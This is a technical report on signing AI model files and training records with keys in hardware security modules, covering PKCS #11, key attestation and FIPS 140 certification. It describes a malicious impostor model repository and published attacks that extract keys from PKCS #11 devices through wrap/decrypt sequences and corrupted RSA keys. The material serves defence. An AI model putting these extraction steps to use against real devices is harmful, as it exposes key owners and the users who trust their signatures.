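# Signing AI model weights and training records with keys held in secure hardware

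## Keys, hashes and signatures, and what there is to sign in an AI model

Model signing means attaching a digital signature to an AI model's files, so that anyone who obtains them can check who released them and whether they have changed since. The signature is a short string of data that the developer computes with a secret key and others check with a matching public key. Banks, certificate authorities and software publishers keep such secret keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that use the keys on request without releasing them. AI developers can do the same, and they can sign records of how they trained a model as well as the model.

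In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small model for finding and masking personal data in documents, and let anyone download its weights, the numbers learned in training. A company that looked for a repository called privacy-filter in early May on Hugging Face, a popular public site for sharing models, could easily have picked the wrong one. The security firm HiddenLayer, in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), described an impostor it found there on 7 May. The attackers had copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word, but they told users to run an extra file, loader.py. On Windows that file fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched it was named as if it verified a checksum. Before Hugging Face took the repository down, it reached the top of the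 site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated that count.

So neither the description nor the popularity of a repository would have helped the company. It needs something that an impostor cannot copy.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, called the digest. Most model-signing tools use SHA-256, whose digest is 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The main weight file of Privacy Filter is 2.8 gigabytes, and its digest begins 06f66b87. A second weight file in the same repository is 5,410 bytes shorter, and its digest begins 9c262cbe. The two digests have no visible relation, and changing a single bit of either file would also produce a digest with no visible relation to the original.

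NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's standard for signatures, requires a hash function to be one-way, meaning that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a digest chosen in advance. It must also be collision-resistant, meaning that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. Collisions exist because there are far more possible files than the 2^256 possible digests of a 256-bit hash. But someone who hashes k random files has only about k²/2 pairs to compare, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so a blind search needs around 2^128 hashes to find a collision. Matching the digest of one particular file takes around 2^256 hashes.

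The relevant one of these figures depends on who is cheating. An outsider who wants to swap a developer's file has to match a digest that the developer has already fixed. A dishonest developer, who can choose both files, could try to prepare a harmless model and a harmful one with the same digest, then show the first to an auditor and ship the second. Collision resistance prevents this, which is why a digest can stand in for one exact sequence of bytes.

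A digest alone does not settle the company's question, though. If it comes from the same web page as the file, whoever replaced the file can replace the digest too. A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key, and there are two operations:

signature = sign(private key, digest)

verify(public key, digest, signature) = accept or reject

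RSA, one of the methods in the standard, shows how the two keys can fit together. The public key is a pair of numbers (n, e) and the private key a pair (n, d). To sign a digest m, the signer computes s = m^d mod n, the remainder when m^d is divided by n. The verifier computes s^e mod n and checks that m comes back. With the toy values n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a digest of 4 gives the signature 4^7 mod 33 = 16, and 16^3 mod 33 is 4 again. Anyone can find d here by factoring 33 into 3 and 11. A real n has 2,048 bits or more, and the security of the method rests on the difficulty of factoring it. (Real schemes also pad the digest before signing.)

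The company therefore hashes the file it downloaded and verifies the signature with the developer's public key. If the signature is valid, someone holding the private key signed this digest. Because the hash function is collision resistant, that person signed this exact file. NIST says the approved methods are designed so that someone without the private key cannot make a valid signature on a different message, even with access to existing signed messages.

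The verifier still needs to know whose public key it is. Anyone can generate a key pair, sign something and, in NIST's example, claim that the signer was the President of the United States. A certificate addresses this problem. It is a small file containing a public key and its owner's name, signed by a certification authority, an organisation responsible for checking that the key belongs to that owner. The verifier then needs to trust only the authority's key in advance.

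Privacy Filter came with a signature file, model.sig, which can be read in a user's copy of the repository, Hugging Face's *Duplicate from openai/privacy-filter*. The file contains a certificate from Sigstore, a free signing service, that binds a key to an e-mail address at openai.com. The address's owner had proved their identity by logging in through GitHub.

Even when a certificate is valid, the company has to know which name to expect on it. The makers of the impostor could have signed their own repository, including loader.py, with a valid certificate in their own name, and the signature would have passed verification. IBM's *Signature verification*, a page of instructions for its Granite models, gives the exact address to look for, though IBM still calls model signing experimental. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and its *Bringing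 Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the command for fetching the certificate to check them against. The README for Privacy Filter does not mention the signature.

### Why the private key belongs in hardware

All of this depends on keeping one number, the signing key, secret. A stolen signing key is worse than a stolen password because the thief can use it without connecting to the owner's systems. A thief with a password must log in to the owner's service, which can record the login, detect that it came from an unusual place, and lock the account. Once the owner changes the password, the stolen one is useless.

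A thief who steals a private key can copy it to his own machine and sign whatever he likes there. Nothing distinguishes his signatures from the owner's, because verification tests only whether the signer had the key. The owner may never learn of the theft. If she does, creating a new key is not enough, since everyone who trusts the old public key will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they are told to reject it. Rejecting the old key also casts doubt on everything she signed honestly, because the thief can put any date he likes in what he signs. An independent timestamp helps with this problem. The standard lists as a benefit of signatures that the signer cannot easily disown them later, but after a theft this also makes it hard for the owner to disown the thief's signatures.

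A hardware security module (HSM) keeps the signing key inside a dedicated device. Software sends the device a digest, and the device computes the signature internally and returns only the signature. An intruder who takes over the server next to it can still request signatures, but only while he has access. When the owner shuts him out, he leaves without the key, and she has a chance of working out from her records what he signed.

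Another way to avoid losing a key is not to keep one for long. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* proposes signing each model with a certificate that is tied to an identity and lasts just long enough to sign that model, so the developer has no long-lived key to guard. The certificate on Privacy Filter, for example, was valid for ten minutes on 21 April 2026. Google recommends this approach as the default because, it says, the average developer does not want to manage keys or replace them after a break-in. Attackers then have reason to target the developer's login instead, which brings back some of the weaknesses of passwords. Sigstore partly compensates for this by recording each signature in a public log, where the owner of the identity can spot any that she did not make.

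### The files of a model and what training leaves behind

People speak of "the model" as one thing, but on disk it is a folder. These are the main files in OpenAI's Privacy Filter repository:

| File | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 2.8 GB | The weights |
| config.json | 3 kB | The shape of the network and the names of its output labels |
| tokenizer.json | 27.9 MB | The table for splitting text into numbered pieces |
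| viterbi_calibration.json | 372 bytes | Settings that make the filter mask more text or less |
| model.sig | 8.7 kB | The signature |

The small files need protection as much as the weight file does. Privacy Filter outputs a class number for each piece of text, and config.json maps that number to a label such as "private person" or, for class 0, "nothing personal here". An attacker who edited a few lines of that table could make the filter let every name through without changing the weights. Developers therefore sign a manifest, which lists the files with the digest of each, instead of the weight file alone. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format published in June 2025, works this way. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature can cover weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets.

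The signature protects only the files listed in the manifest. In the copy of Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, the signed manifest lists four files, all from a subfolder called "original". The usual loading command reads the weight file at the top level of the repository, which has a different digest and is not on the list. That file is probably a conversion of the same weights into the format Hugging Face's software expects. But a company that verified the signature and then loaded the model with the usual command would still be running a weight file that the signature does not cover.

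Some models also include program code. The genuine Privacy Filter has none, so loader.py was the clearest sign of the fake. Code can also be less visible. Some older formats for saving weights can carry instructions that run as soon as someone opens the file. In July 2026, Mascellino's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reported three flaws in a widely used library that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it. Hubs differ in how much they check. PyTorch Hub, which loads models straight from public code repositories, does no automatic scanning or integrity checking, according to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025).

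Size is the other practical difference from ordinary software. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports model sizes from under a gigabyte to more than a terabyte. The signer and every verifier must read the entire model to compute the digests.

The training run behind such a folder produces many more files, most of which stay with the developer. They include checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals so that a crash does not destroy weeks of work, logs of how the model's error fell and which machines failed, and lists of the training data. *Sentry* (2025) counts datasets, algorithms, configurations and software frameworks, as well as models, among the artifacts of machine learning. All of these are files, so a developer can hash and sign them. For Privacy Filter, OpenAI describes in a few sentences how it trained a text-generating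 model, converted a checkpoint of that model into one that labels text, and trained the result further on labelled examples. The repository contains neither the intermediate checkpoint nor the logs.

### Three claims that share the word "attestation"

Engineers call many sorts of signed statement an "attestation". Sharif, in an individual's draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, applies the word both to collections of training data and to the deployment of a finished model. Chip makers use it for a statement signed by a processor's own key about the code it is running. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, is more careful. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) separates claims about a model's integrity, its provenance and its properties, and adds to each the words "as attested by identity A". In plainer terms, a signer may be saying that

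- these bytes are unchanged and come from X;
- these bytes were produced by process P;
- these bytes behave in manner B.

The company needs only the files, the signature and the right public key to check that the bytes are unchanged, and it does not have to trust the hub in between. The Privacy Filter case suggests that CoSAI overstates this protection when it writes that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor, and that nobody can pass off a model as the work of a producer who signs everything. OpenAI had signed files of the genuine release sixteen days before HiddenLayer found the impostor. The attackers did not need to forge a signature, because signing protects only users who check for it.

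A claim about how a model was trained is different, because the company has nothing to check it against. Nobody can read a list of training data off 2.8 gigabytes of weights, and the digest would be the same whatever OpenAI said about the training. OpenAI's account of the training is not among the signed files, and it names no training datasets, as an outside contributor pointed out in a proposed change to the model's Hugging Face page, *Add data attribution section for AI transparency*. If OpenAI had signed a full list, the company would have had a claim it could firmly attribute to OpenAI. Such attribution is useful, and CoSAI builds its whole scheme on it. Users decide whose claims to believe, and stop believing a signer who turns out to have lied. But they must still trust the signer and assume that the signer's own systems are sound. Google states the same assumption when it promises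 that users can rely on signed models provided nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Claims about behaviour are in one way easier to test than claims about process, because the company can run the model. OpenAI reported an F1 score of 96% for Privacy Filter on a public benchmark of personal data. F1 combines the share of personal data that the filter finds with the share of its findings that are correct. Anyone with the same bytes and the same benchmark can repeat the measurement. But the score covers only the texts in the benchmark, while the company cares about its own documents, and perhaps about inputs chosen by an attacker. Google warns of tampering that adds a new behaviour triggered only by specific inputs, which an ordinary test would miss. CoSAI encourages developers to sign such scores, but acknowledges that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness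 or robustness.

In all three cases, an HSM receives a digest, which is 32 bytes long if the hash is SHA-256. The HSM cannot determine from the digest where a model came from or what it will do. The rest of this report examines which of the three claims a key kept in an HSM can support.

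## How PKCS #11 keeps a private key inside the device

To sign a manifest with a key in an HSM, the developer's software sends commands to the HSM. Most HSMs accept them through PKCS #11, a programming interface that the company RSA Security published in the 1990s and the standards body OASIS now maintains. Because vendors share the interface, a developer can change HSMs without rewriting the signing software. The newest version, *PKCS #11 Specification Version 3.2* (2025), adds signature methods meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. In May 2026 OASIS was preparing to announce it as a full standard.

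An intruder on the server connected to the HSM can send it the same PKCS #11 commands as the signing software. The HSM's responses determine whether the intruder can get the key itself or only signatures.

### From slot to signature

In PKCS #11, a slot is a place where a device may be present, like a card reader, and a token is the device as it appears to software. One HSM can contain several tokens, each with its own keys. A session is a connection between a program and a token. The keys and certificates on a token are objects, and a program refers to each one by a number called a handle. Each object has attributes, which are named settings such as whether a key may be used to sign. The security officer sets up the token and its PINs but cannot use the keys. An ordinary user can use the keys after logging in with a PIN.

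A developer who creates a key and signs a manifest with it goes through these steps:

| Step | Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the token | C_GetSlotList | A request | A list of slots |
| Open a session | C_OpenSession | The slot's number | A session handle |
| Log in | C_Login | The PIN | Success or an error |
| Create the key pair | C_GenerateKeyPair | The algorithm and a template of attributes for each key | Two key handles |
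| Read the public key | C_GetAttributeValue | The public key's handle | The public key |
| Choose key and method | C_SignInit | The private key's handle and the signature method | Success or an error |
| Sign | C_Sign | The digest | The signature |

The private key appears in neither column. The device generates it from its own random numbers and returns only a handle, which a thief could not use outside that device. The developer creates the key once. For each later release, the program opens a session, logs in, looks up the key and calls the last two functions.

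PKCS #11 also has signature methods that hash the data inside the device. With one of these, a developer could send the whole manifest instead of its digest. The manifest contains only file names and digests, so the device would still not receive the weights.

An intruder on the server can often capture the PIN on its way to the device. The designers of PKCS #11 anticipated this and claimed that rogue programs and eavesdroppers cannot compromise keys marked "sensitive", "since a key that is sensitive will always remain sensitive" (quoted in Clulow, 2003, *On the Security of PKCS #11*). If the claim holds, even an intruder who has the PIN cannot extract the key from the device.

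### The attributes that lock a key

Two attributes mainly control whether a private key can leave the device. If CKA_SENSITIVE is true, the device does not reveal the key unencrypted. If CKA_EXTRACTABLE is true, a user can export the key encrypted under another key, which is known as wrapping. Setting CKA_EXTRACTABLE to false blocks wrapping and, under OASIS's rules, also blocks reading the key unencrypted, whatever the value of CKA_SENSITIVE. A key is therefore non-exportable only if CKA_EXTRACTABLE is false, because a sensitive key that is extractable can still be wrapped and exported.

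After creating the key, a user can change CKA_SENSITIVE only from false to true and CKA_EXTRACTABLE only from true to false. Without this rule, an intruder with the PIN could turn the protection off, read the key and turn the protection back on.

The one-way rule protects a key only from the moment someone locks it. Suppose an engineer generates a key on his laptop, keeps a copy, loads the key into the HSM and then marks it sensitive and non-extractable. The two attributes now have the same values as they would for a key that the HSM had made itself. The device therefore maintains three more attributes, which no user can write:

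- CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE is true if CKA_SENSITIVE has been true for the key's whole life.
- CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE is true if CKA_EXTRACTABLE has been false for the key's whole life.
- CKA_LOCAL is true if the device generated the key itself, or copied it from a key that it had generated.

For the engineer's key, all three are false.

CKA_WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED is for keys that must be exportable. If this attribute is true, the device wraps the key only under a wrapping key marked CKA_TRUSTED, and only the security officer can apply that mark. On Entrust's HSMs, according to Entrust's *Attributes*, the officer signs a certificate that the device stores with the wrapping key and can check when wrapping another key. An intruder with an ordinary user's PIN cannot make such a certificate.

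A template for the private half of a model-signing key might look like this:

| Line | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| CKA_TOKEN = true | Losing the key when the session ends |
| CKA_PRIVATE = true | Use of the key without logging in |
| CKA_SENSITIVE = true | Reading the key in the clear |
| CKA_EXTRACTABLE = false | Exporting the key under another key |
| CKA_SIGN = true | Nothing; it allows the key to sign |
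| CKA_DECRYPT, CKA_UNWRAP, CKA_DERIVE = false | Use of the key for other jobs, which could conflict with signing |
| CKA_ALLOWED_MECHANISMS = one padded signature method | Signing by an unsafe method that the device also supports |
| CKA_MODIFIABLE = false | Later changes to these settings |
| CKA_COPYABLE = false | A second copy with different settings |

The developer should write out every line because some defaults differ between devices. CKA_WRAP_WITH_TRUSTED is left out because nothing can wrap this key.

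The line about allowed mechanisms matters most for RSA, because many devices also offer "raw" RSA, without padding. An intruder could multiply two raw signatures to get a valid signature on a number that the device never received. With the toy key n = 33 and d = 7, for example, the raw signature on 4 is 16 and the raw signature on 2 is 29. Their product is 464, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33, and 2 is the correct signature on 8 (2^3 = 8).

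Some attributes do less than their names suggest. Setting CKA_END_DATE, for example, does not make a key stop working after that date. The OASIS standard describes the date as for reference only, and Entrust's devices ignore it. A developer who wants the key to expire has to put the date in the certificate, where verifiers can check it.

### Wrapping, and how it can leak a key

Wrapping lets people move keys between devices and store backups. C_WrapKey takes the handles of two keys and returns one key encrypted under the other. C_UnwrapKey takes the encrypted key, decrypts it inside the device and returns a new handle.

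The trouble starts when one key has two roles. Suppose a signing key S is sensitive but extractable. The token also holds a symmetric key K, meaning that the same key encrypts and decrypts, and K's attributes allow it both to wrap keys and to decrypt data. An intruder with the PIN sends two commands:

C_WrapKey(K, S) → S encrypted under K

C_Decrypt(K, S encrypted under K) → S in the clear

Each command is legitimate by itself. The wrapped key is a string of encrypted bytes with nothing to mark it as a key, so C_Decrypt decrypts it like any other message. If no key on the token can both wrap and decrypt, the intruder can try to create one.

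Clulow published this attack in 2003 and showed why banning keys from having both roles is not enough. Wrapping does not preserve a key's attributes, so if K is extractable, the intruder can export it and import it twice, once as a wrapping key and once as a decryption key. The token then has two handles for the same key, and neither breaks the ban. Some devices accept any public key for wrapping, and on these the intruder does not need K. He can supply his own public key, receive S encrypted under it and decrypt S outside the device.

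Another of Clulow's attacks targets private keys. A wrapped RSA key contains several numbers, including the two primes whose product is n. The intruder alters one block of the encrypted key and imports the result. If the device does not check that the numbers are still consistent, it accepts the damaged key, and the signatures it makes with that key can reveal the original.

This works because devices usually speed up RSA signing by computing the signature separately for each prime and then combining the results. In the toy example the primes are 3 and 11, and the correct signature on 4 is 16. If the damage spoils only the calculation for 11, the device might return 28. The intruder computes 28^3 mod 33 = 7 and subtracts 4 to get 3, which is one of the primes. With full-sized numbers, the difference shares a factor with n, and an ordinary laptop can find that factor at once.

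All these attacks need an extractable key, so they do not refute the designers' claim about keys that are both sensitive and unextractable. Clulow found other attacks that refute this claim for symmetric keys. One PKCS #11 function makes a new key by combining a stored key with data that the user supplies. An intruder can use it to make 2^16 variants of a key for DES, an old cipher with 56-bit keys, and then search for all of them at once. The intruder needs about 2^39 guesses on average to find one variant and can then work out the original key from it. A machine that cost about $1,000 had already done a search of that size in 22 hours. A model-signing key is not a DES key, but if a developer has exported it under a weak wrapping key, anyone who breaks the wrapping key gets the signing key too.

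Clulow concluded that manufacturers could fix some of these problems in their own devices, but others required a change to the standard. He wanted wrapped keys to carry an authentication code so that a device could reject altered or forged ones. Version 3.2 of PKCS #11 has functions for authenticated wrapping.

### Tests of real devices and a proof

*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and colleagues, 2010) describes Tookan, a program that tests devices for these weaknesses. Tookan probes a device to determine which commands it accepts and builds a formal model of it. Software called a model checker then searches possible sequences of commands for one that reveals a key, and Tookan runs any sequence it finds on the real device. Nine of the 17 commercial tokens tested were vulnerable, and the other eight had severely restricted functions.

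The results on secgroup's *Tookan* website suggest that this split came from key wrapping. Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was open to attack, and the rest were safe because they could not. Several devices returned the value of a sensitive key on request, without any clever sequence, including the SecurID 800 from RSA, the company that had written the standard. On a Siemens smart card, Tookan could read keys marked unextractable if they were not also marked sensitive, although the standard forbids this. That is a good reason to put both lines in the template, even though one should be enough.

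These devices are now at least sixteen years old, and most were USB sticks and smart cards, much smaller than the HSMs a model developer would probably use. The group also found the wrap/decrypt attack in a vendor's HSM simulator. These tests show that a device can accept an attribute and then fail to enforce it, but I would not infer a failure rate for today's HSMs from them.

The same group proposed a safer set of rules for symmetric keys, which Tookan could not break. Stanley-Oakes (2018), in *A Provably Secure PKCS#11 Configuration Without Authenticated Attributes*, found that these rules let one key both encrypt data and unwrap keys. An intruder could therefore encrypt a key he knew as if it were data, then unwrap the result to load that key into the device.

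Stanley-Oakes closed the gap and extended the rules to cover signatures. The most trusted wrapping keys cannot be wrapped for export, and they cannot encrypt or decrypt data. Signing keys can be exported under a wrapping key, but they cannot wrap, unwrap or decrypt anything. The device gives an imported key fixed attributes, whatever the user requests, because the key's old attributes were not exported with it.

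He then proved that an attacker who sends any commands he likes, and who even learns some of the keys along the way, gains little over someone attacking the underlying cryptography directly. The attacker's advantage, roughly how much better he does than chance, is at most

ε′ = n[(8n² + 4n + 1)ε₁ + 2ε₂ + ε₃ + ε₄]

Here n is the number of keys, ε₁ is an attacker's advantage in breaking the secrecy of the symmetric encryption, ε₂ in forging an encrypted message, ε₃ in breaking the public-key encryption and ε₄ in forging a signature. With 1,000 keys, the factor in front of ε₁ is about eight billion. Stanley-Oakes acknowledges that the bound is far from tight. The bound is still reassuring if the encryption is strong enough that ε₁ is tiny.

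The proof assumes that nobody wraps keys under public keys. It also assumes that the devices have another secure way to share their first wrapping keys and an authenticated way to exchange public keys. The encryption used for wrapping must reveal forgeries, and a device must never confuse public, private and symmetric keys. Above all, the device must follow the rules, so the proof does not cover a token that returns a sensitive key on request.

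A developer with one signing key can avoid most of this by never making the key extractable. Then there is no wrapped copy to decrypt or damage. The remaining risk is that the device does not enforce the key's attributes.

### Backup and cloning

A key that exists in only one device is lost when that device breaks. PKCS #11's own backup method is to wrap the key and unwrap it in another device, which requires CKA_EXTRACTABLE to be true. Because the second device did not generate the key, its copy has CKA_LOCAL, CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE and CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE set to false.

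Vendors therefore provide their own backup methods outside PKCS #11. Some HSMs have a cloning protocol, in which one device encrypts its keys so that only another device from the same vendor, set up by the same owner, can read them. Entrust's devices save permanent keys as "key blobs", encrypted files that the owner can keep on an ordinary disk and back up like any other file. A group of HSMs can share the master key that protects the blobs, so any of them can load the same signing key.

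A key in such a system can exist in several places even with CKA_EXTRACTABLE set to false, because the attribute controls PKCS #11 commands and the vendor's backup operates below that interface. "The key never leaves the device" then means that the key never leaves a set of devices in usable form. Anyone who can add a device to the set can make another working copy, so the key's security depends on who holds the administrators' cards and passwords, and on how many of those people must agree.

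A model developer may not need a backup of its signing key. If the key is lost, the old signatures remain valid, because verifying them takes only the public key. Losing a decryption key is worse, since the data it decrypts is lost too. The developer can create a second signing key in a second HSM in advance, get a certificate for it, and tell users to accept either key. If one HSM fails, the developer signs the next model with the key in the other. Users have to keep track of an extra key, but no private key ever exists in two places.

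### How an outsider can check

The developer can tell a customer that CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE is true, but the customer cannot log in to her HSM to check. She also has reason for caution, because she reads the value through a software library on her own server. OASIS's definition of a cryptographic device includes "software-only" devices. A program that keeps its keys in a file on disk can provide the PKCS #11 interface and return "true" for every protective attribute.

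HSM vendors address this with key attestation, in which the device signs a statement about one of its keys. The statement typically contains the public key, the values of attributes such as CKA_EXTRACTABLE, CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE and CKA_LOCAL, and the device's model, serial number and firmware version. It may also contain a random number chosen by the recipient, which shows that the statement is fresh. The device signs the statement with a key that it uses only for attestation. The vendor usually installs or certifies that key during manufacture, and the certificate chain ends at the vendor's root key.

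To check the claim, the customer verifies the chain of certificates from the vendor's root to the device, then the device's signature on the attestation. He also checks that the public key in the attestation is the one that verifies the model's signature. Otherwise, the developer could show him an attestation for a well-protected key but sign the model with a different key stored on her laptop.

If a device attested a year ago that a key was non-extractable, the key should still be non-extractable today, because under the one-way rule no command can change the attribute back. The attestation may no longer hold after a firmware change, since the new firmware might not enforce the rule.

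Until recently each vendor used its own format, which made attestations hard to process automatically. *PKIX Key Attestation* (Ounsworth, 2023) proposed a common format so that certification authorities would not have to support every vendor's. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, was still working on the proposal in July 2026. That month, *Evidence Encoding for Hardware Security Modules* (Fiset, Ounsworth and colleagues, 2026) described a vendor-neutral format for claims about an HSM and the keys inside it. A related draft, *Use of Remote Attestation with Certificate Signing Requests* (Ounsworth, Tschofenig and Birkholz, 2024), lets a developer attach this evidence to a certificate request.

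An attestation in any format requires the customer to trust the vendor. A dishonest vendor, or one compelled by a government, could certify an attestation key held in ordinary software. An attacker who extracted the attestation key from a single HSM could sign false statements about any key. A genuine device with a bug like those Tookan found would correctly report that CKA_EXTRACTABLE is false but still leak the key to anyone who sent the right commands. The PKCS #11 attributes in an attestation also don't show how many clones of the key exist, so the customer has to ask about those separately.

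The company that downloads a model will rarely see an attestation. In the arrangement Ounsworth describes, the certification authority examines the attestation before issuing the certificate and may include some or all of it in the certificate. If the authority includes none of it, the company has to rely on the authority's stated policy of certifying only keys held in hardware.

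## What a FIPS 140 certificate tests and what it leaves out

A customer who relies on an attestation from an HSM also relies on the HSM itself, which they cannot take apart to check. They can instead rely on an independent examination under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic devices and software. Certification authorities and browser makers also use the standard in the common rules they agree on through the CA/Browser Forum. Since June 2023, those rules have required anyone with a publicly trusted code-signing certificate to keep the key in hardware certified to at least FIPS 140-2 Level 2 or a comparable grade under Common Criteria, an international certification scheme.

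### What the certificate covers

A FIPS 140 certificate applies to a module, which can be a device, software or a combination of the two. The vendor draws a boundary around the module, and a laboratory tests what is inside it. For an HSM, the boundary usually follows the case of the card or appliance. The application that sends digests to the HSM is outside the boundary. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) points out that the access controls around the HSM, the people who hold the operator cards and the ceremony that created the first keys are also outside it.

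NIST lists each certificate on its website with the exact versions of the module, the configuration that the laboratory tested and any conditions. A common condition is "When operated in approved mode". In this mode the module offers only services that meet NIST's rules on algorithms and keys. On many HSMs an administrator can turn this mode off. An unnamed sales engineer at a large HSM vendor told 808bits that over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled HSMs turn it off, though this is one person's estimate. A developer who has turned it off could still truthfully tell her customers that her HSM model has a certificate. A careful customer would compare the firmware version on the certificate with the version in the device's attestation, and ask the developer which mode the device runs in.

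### From the laboratory to the certificate

NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issue the certificates through a joint programme, the CMVP, which they announced in 1995. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, they have validated more than 5,000 modules since then. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to test the module, and the programme's staff review the laboratory's report.

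The *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (NIST and Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2025) describes how a module gets a certificate. A laboratory runs the module's algorithms on test inputs and compares the results with known answers. It also assesses the source of random numbers, which needs its own certificate. It then checks a list of assertions, which are statements that must be true of any module at the security level the vendor is seeking. For each assertion, the vendor supplies documents and the laboratory carries out prescribed tests. The vendor corrects whatever fails. When everything passes, the laboratory submits its report, and the programme's reviewers send back comments until they are satisfied. The certificate then normally stays active for five years.

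If someone later finds a flaw, the two agencies and the laboratory investigate. They can revoke the certificate, add a warning to it or leave it unchanged. NIST also has the laboratory's accreditor look into how the laboratory ran its tests.

Testing one assertion at a time works for requirements that a tester can check separately, but it can miss some attacks that combine commands. Clulow's wrap/decrypt attack on PKCS #11 devices uses two commands that are each legitimate, so a device could meet the requirements for both and still reveal an extractable key.

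### The four levels

FIPS 140-3 takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, which sorts them into 11 areas and sets four levels. The levels differ most in physical protection and login:

| Level | Physical protection | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts; nothing for software | None required |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show if someone has opened the device (tamper evidence) | By role, such as "operator" |
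| 3 | A strong case, and erasure of the keys if someone opens a cover (tamper response); protection against extreme temperature and voltage, or tests showing that they do not compromise the device | By individual identity |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device, which erase the keys if someone breaks in from any side; built-in protection against extreme temperature and voltage | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

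Temperature and voltage matter because an attacker can use them to make a chip miscalculate. A single faulty RSA signature can be enough to factor the public key, as happened with the damaged keys described earlier.

A module's overall level is the lowest level it receives in any area, so a vendor can advertise Level 3 physical security on a product that is only Level 2 overall.

Level 1 gives a signing key little protection, because a software library can meet it. In July 2026, Red Hat received certificate 5366 for libgcrypt, a cryptographic library in its Linux system. The certificate is Level 1, according to sec-certs, a project that collects public certification data. A key used by such a library sits in the server's ordinary memory, where an intruder with administrator rights can copy it. A developer who says only that she uses "FIPS-certified cryptography" may not have an HSM.

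Level 2 is better than Level 1, but its seals help only if someone inspects them, and a thief who takes the whole device can break them elsewhere. Level 3 is a more sensible minimum for an important signing key, because the device is built to erase the key when someone opens it. Its individual logins also help the owner work out who used the key. Level 4 is worth paying for when the HSM is in a building its owner does not control, or when customers want assurance that even the owner cannot extract the key.

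The extra physical protection does little against an intruder on the server connected to the HSM, because the intruder can send the HSM ordinary commands without opening its case.

### The end of FIPS 140-2

The CMVP began validating modules under FIPS 140-3, the current version of the standard, in September 2020. Certificates under the previous version, FIPS 140-2, could stay active until 21 September 2026, when all remaining ones would move to a "historical" list, according to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. NIST's main programme page also gives 21 September, but a table on the *Transition Effort* page gives 22 September. Ivezic (2026) covered the change on the day in *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*.

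A module's move to the historical list mainly affects US federal agencies that are buying equipment. NIST tells them not to include historical modules in new procurements. They may keep using the ones they have if they judge the risk acceptable, and they may even buy more for an existing system. They may not use a revoked module at all.

An HSM with a FIPS 140-2 certificate protected a key as well on 22 September as on the 20th, and its signatures remain valid. NIST says the new version of the standard made few major technical changes to the requirements. The rule does not bind a private AI developer, but the developer may have to replace its HSM if a government customer or its certification authority insists on an active certificate.

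### The queue, and the problem of patches

Certification is slow. Amazon's Nitro Card Security Engine, a module for its cloud servers, entered the CMVP's public queue on 24 May 2025 and reached the final stage on 5 June 2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* gives the total as at least 377 days. The report waited 329 days for a reviewer, the review took 25, and the exchange of comments took another 23. These figures exclude the laboratory's earlier work. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) illustrates the whole route with OpenSSL, a very widely used cryptographic library. Version 3.5 came out in April 2025, and its certificate followed about 19 months later, in November 2026.

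Celi, Calis and other NIST staff acknowledge in *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* that reviews have struggled to keep pace with the number of modules and the speed of software releases. The wait for a reviewer seems to have become shorter, though. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) showed 13 named modules waiting for review to begin, nine of which had entered that stage within the previous five weeks. The other four, all SK hynix storage drives, had been there since 2025. The list of 181 modules also included HSMs from Entrust, Thales, IBM, Utimaco and Amazon at later stages.

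Delay matters most when a certified module is found to have a vulnerability. The certificate covers exact versions, so the vendor's patched firmware is not certified when it comes out. The manual from NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security provides a faster way to certify the patch. A laboratory confirms that the security changes only fix the published vulnerability, repeats the tests they affect and runs a set of standard checks. The programme then adds the new version to the certificate and normally removes the old one.

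Until the patched firmware is validated, the certificate covers only the vulnerable version. A federal agency must then choose between running firmware with a known vulnerability and installing a patch that isn't validated, and NIST regards data protected by non-validated cryptography as unprotected plaintext. A model developer who isn't bound by these rules should install the patch, though she may have to explain to customers why the firmware version in her HSM's attestation is missing from the certificate.

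### Failures in certified products

808bits lists several serious flaws that reached customers in validated modules. The best known is ROCA, which Nemec, Sys, Svenda and colleagues published in October 2017 as *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. It affected RSA keys generated by chips from the manufacturer Infineon. To save time, Infineon's software chose primes of a special form:

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

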